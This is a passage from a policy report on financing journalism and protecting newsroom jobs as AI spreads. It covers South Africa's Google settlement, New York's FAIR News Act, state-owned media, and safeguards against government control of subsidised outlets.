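South Africa's settlement with Google is the best current example of a journalism fund that taxpayers don't pay for. It is worth R688 million (about $40 million) over five years. Markovitz lists the amounts below, which account for about R654 million of it.

| Purpose | Per year | Years | Total |
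|---|---|---|---|
| Google News Showcase, which pays national publishers and the public broadcaster for articles | R71m | 5 | R355m |
| AI Innovation Fund for mainstream media | R45m | 3 | R135m |
| Digital News Transformation Fund for small and community media | R38m | 3 | R114m |
| Matching grants linked to that fund | R19m | 2 | R38m |
| Training | about R4m | 3 | R11.6m |

Google had promised the R114 million the year before, so the new money is at most R574 million. The Commission's provisional report had recommended up to R500 million a year for up to five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *South Africa Penalizes Google, Meta for Antitrust Moves* (2025). The final sum is 28% of that maximum.

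The Commission also dropped a proposed levy of 5–10% on the big platforms. Markovitz attributes this partly to US threats of retaliation against countries that tax digital companies. Meta offered advertising credits and other help instead of cash, which Daily Maverick called "half-hearted". The social network X and its AI affiliate xAI dropped their appeals in November 2026 and paid nothing (TechCentral's *X and xAI escape a payout in South Africa's media inquiry* (2026)).

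The money has reached small publishers. The Digital News Transformation Fund gave R10.5 million to 21 newsrooms in its first round, according to an article the fund sponsored (Mail & Guardian's *Independent newsrooms build digital audiences as transformation fund gains momentum* (2026)). In its third round it gave about R20.1 million to 28 publishers (Bizcommunity's *DNTF's latest funding round awards R20m to independent news publishers*). The grants averaged R500,000 in the first round and about R718,000 in the third. The fund stresses new digital platforms and audience growth, which are weak evidence of whether anyone kept a job.

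Large newsrooms kept shrinking. By August 2026, 171 staff at the television channel eNCA faced possible redundancy, and the publisher Media24 was restructuring more than 100 newsroom posts, with another 19 under threat (Moxii Africa's *Jobs bloodbath in media*). That is about 290 posts in total. Spread evenly, the Google settlement comes to R138 million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a journalist costs R400,000 a year. The settlement would then pay for 344 people if all of it went to salaries.

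The settlement gives nearly 12 times as much to the AI Innovation Fund as to training, and a publisher could use its grant to buy software that replaces its sub-editors. A ministry that negotiates a similar deal should make AI grants conditional on keeping editorial headcount for a set period, and ask each recipient to report its staff numbers.

The main objection to making platforms pay for news is that they can stop carrying it. After Canada passed a law requiring this in 2023, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in the country. A small country has less bargaining power than Canada. It can strengthen its position by bargaining together with its neighbours or, as the South African commission recommends, by exempting publishers from competition law so that they can negotiate jointly.

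AI companies are a second possible source of money, but South Africa didn't get any from them for training data. AI companies there must let publishers block the use of their articles for training and summaries, as in the European Union, but don't have to pay for articles they have already used. Markovitz expects that making them pay would require new legislation. If a government sets up compulsory licensing, the law should set the share for journalists and freelancers, because otherwise publishers will collect all the money.

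### State-owned media

A government can set staffing rules for its own outlets without passing a law for private ones. This matters in Jordan and Tunisia, where the state owns or part-owns several large newsrooms. Neither government seems to have published rules on AI and jobs in state media.

The conditions a government attaches to public money affect media jobs. From 2019 the South African government gave its public broadcaster, the SABC, a R3.2 billion rescue package that required it to cut costs, and job losses followed in 2021. A ministry could instead require recipients to make AI cuts only by attrition, publish a list of the AI tools they use and offer retraining before any redundancy.

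Reducing staff through attrition still costs money. Suppose AI makes 40 of an outlet's 400 posts unnecessary and 20 people leave each year. The surplus takes two years to disappear and averages 20 people over that time. At 300 a month each, they cost 20 × 300 × 24 = 144,000. Private competitors will complain that taxpayers are paying for idle staff, and they will be partly right. The money is better spent if the surplus staff move to work the outlet has neglected, such as reporting from towns outside the capital.

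### A scheme for media workers or for everyone?

New York's proposed FAIR News Act is an example of job protection written for one industry. The first version, from July 2025, says the state has a "strong interest in the preservation of human news work". It would have barred media employers from using generative AI in a way that led to dismissals, shorter hours or the transfer of existing duties. It also required employers to tell staff about AI tools, have a person review AI content and get workers' consent before training AI on their work (New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025)).

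The ban was too broad to work. Taken literally, it would have stopped a newspaper from letting a reporter use software to transcribe interviews that an assistant used to type. The final version of the FAIR News Act drops the section on workplace protections and deals only with labels on content that AI has "substantially" created. The Senate passed it 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1 (Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026)). The NewsGuild of New York (2026) called it "an important first step", but a newspaper could replace every proofreader with software and still comply.

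Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill, and had apparently done neither by early December. In November she vetoed a different bill, which would have required chatbots to warn users about errors, partly because it might have violated free speech (Campbell (2026), *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Opponents of the news bill make the same objection to it.

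There are good reasons to support journalism and to extend insurance to freelancers, but they don't explain why a dismissed sub-editor should get more income support than a dismissed bookkeeper with the same rent. When a town loses its only reporter, its other residents lose something they used, such as a record of what the council decided, while a firm that loses a bookkeeper mostly bears the loss itself. Media work also depends unusually heavily on freelancers, whom general schemes leave out.

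A general scheme is also easier to fund. In the costing above, the 3,000 media staff who keep their jobs earn 10.8 million a year in total, so a fund for media staff alone would have to take 20% of their pay to raise 2.16 million. A national fund with a million contributors on the same wage would need 0.06% of pay to cover the same people. It would have to cover other occupations too, but they are unlikely to lose a quarter of their jobs in the same year.

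A scheme only for people who lose their jobs to AI would be even worse, because someone would have to prove the cause of each layoff. The US programme for workers who lost their jobs to trade required officials to investigate whether foreign competition had caused each group's layoffs, and people used up their savings while they waited. With AI, the same proofreader could qualify or not depending on whether the employer ticked a box blaming AI for the layoff. It is probably best to give all laid-off workers the same notice, income support and retraining, whatever the cause, and to keep a separate, smaller budget for journalism itself.

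### When support becomes control

Governments can put pressure on newsrooms by threatening to withdraw funding, and they can exclude critics by deciding who counts as a journalist. In 2013, Jordan blocked about 300 news websites because they had not obtained a licence under a new law. Jordanian law also reserves the title of journalist for members of the Jordan Press Association. If an AI support scheme used that membership to decide who qualifies, it would exclude many online reporters and freelancers, and the people who control admission to the association would decide who could receive money.

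Labelling rules carry a similar risk. New York's bill would let the attorney general demand documents from news organisations, seek fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones, and ask a court to stop publication (R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026)). Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warns that such powers tempt governments to skew public debate in their favour. Where a decree already allows prison sentences for false news, as in Tunisia, a prosecutor could add a charge for a missing AI label.

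Payments to individuals carry the least risk of political interference. An unemployed reporter who has paid contributions is entitled to unemployment benefit whatever they wrote, and a minister can't withhold it without breaking a rule that applies to everyone. Grants to outlets carry the most risk, and governments have used several safeguards to limit it.

- Canada's Local Journalism Initiative pays for reporters in places with little coverage, but industry organisations choose the recipients, not the government.
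- The European Media Freedom Act, in force across the EU since August 2025, requires public bodies to spend their advertising money by published criteria and to report each year how much they paid to whom.
- Google News Showcase and some other benefits of the South African settlement go only to publishers that belong to the Press Council or the Broadcasting Complaints Commission, which handle complaints independently of the state.

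The South African rule protects standards without giving officials a say, but it moves power to two bodies that have little money. Markovitz points out that the settlement funds neither, although more publishers now depend on their decisions. A ministry that copies the rule should give such bodies a fixed grant for several years, so that no minister can punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting their money in the next budget.

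Where possible, a formula is a better way to allocate newsroom subsidies than a committee. For example, the state could pay each outlet a fixed amount per editorial employee in the social insurance records, up to a cap. Officials would then only have to check a headcount, and a newspaper that criticises the government would get the same as one with equal staff that praises it. But the formula would also reward propaganda outlets with large staffs, and the cap would only limit how much they receive.

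### Could the rules close the outlets?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that rules on AI hurt the smallest newsrooms most. A national paper can pay lawyers and absorb the cost, while a local one may give up tools that would have helped it cover council meetings. This argument is stronger against a ban on AI layoffs than against a labeling requirement.

Suppose an outlet has 20 staff and AI would let it manage with 16. Under a ban, all 20 keep their jobs unless the outlet closes, in which case all 20 lose them. If the ban raises the chance of closure by more than 20 percentage points, it destroys more jobs than it saves on average. In a country where laid-off staff would search for work for 20 months, a ban is a serious risk for an outlet that already loses money.

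Notice is a much smaller burden. If the same outlet pays each person 300 a month, keeping the four people for another 60 days costs 2,400, against a monthly payroll of 6,000. An outlet that can't survive that cost was probably about to close anyway. It is also far from certain that AI would have saved it, since McClatchy's rewriting tool didn't prevent the September layoffs.

A framework can let a publisher that says it can't afford the notice period apply to shorten it, if it shows its accounts to the labour inspectorate and staff representatives. The insurance fund would pay wages for the weeks cut, and the state would recover the money if the publisher returns to profit. To keep the press independent, the decision should depend only on the accounts, and the publisher should be able to appeal to a court.
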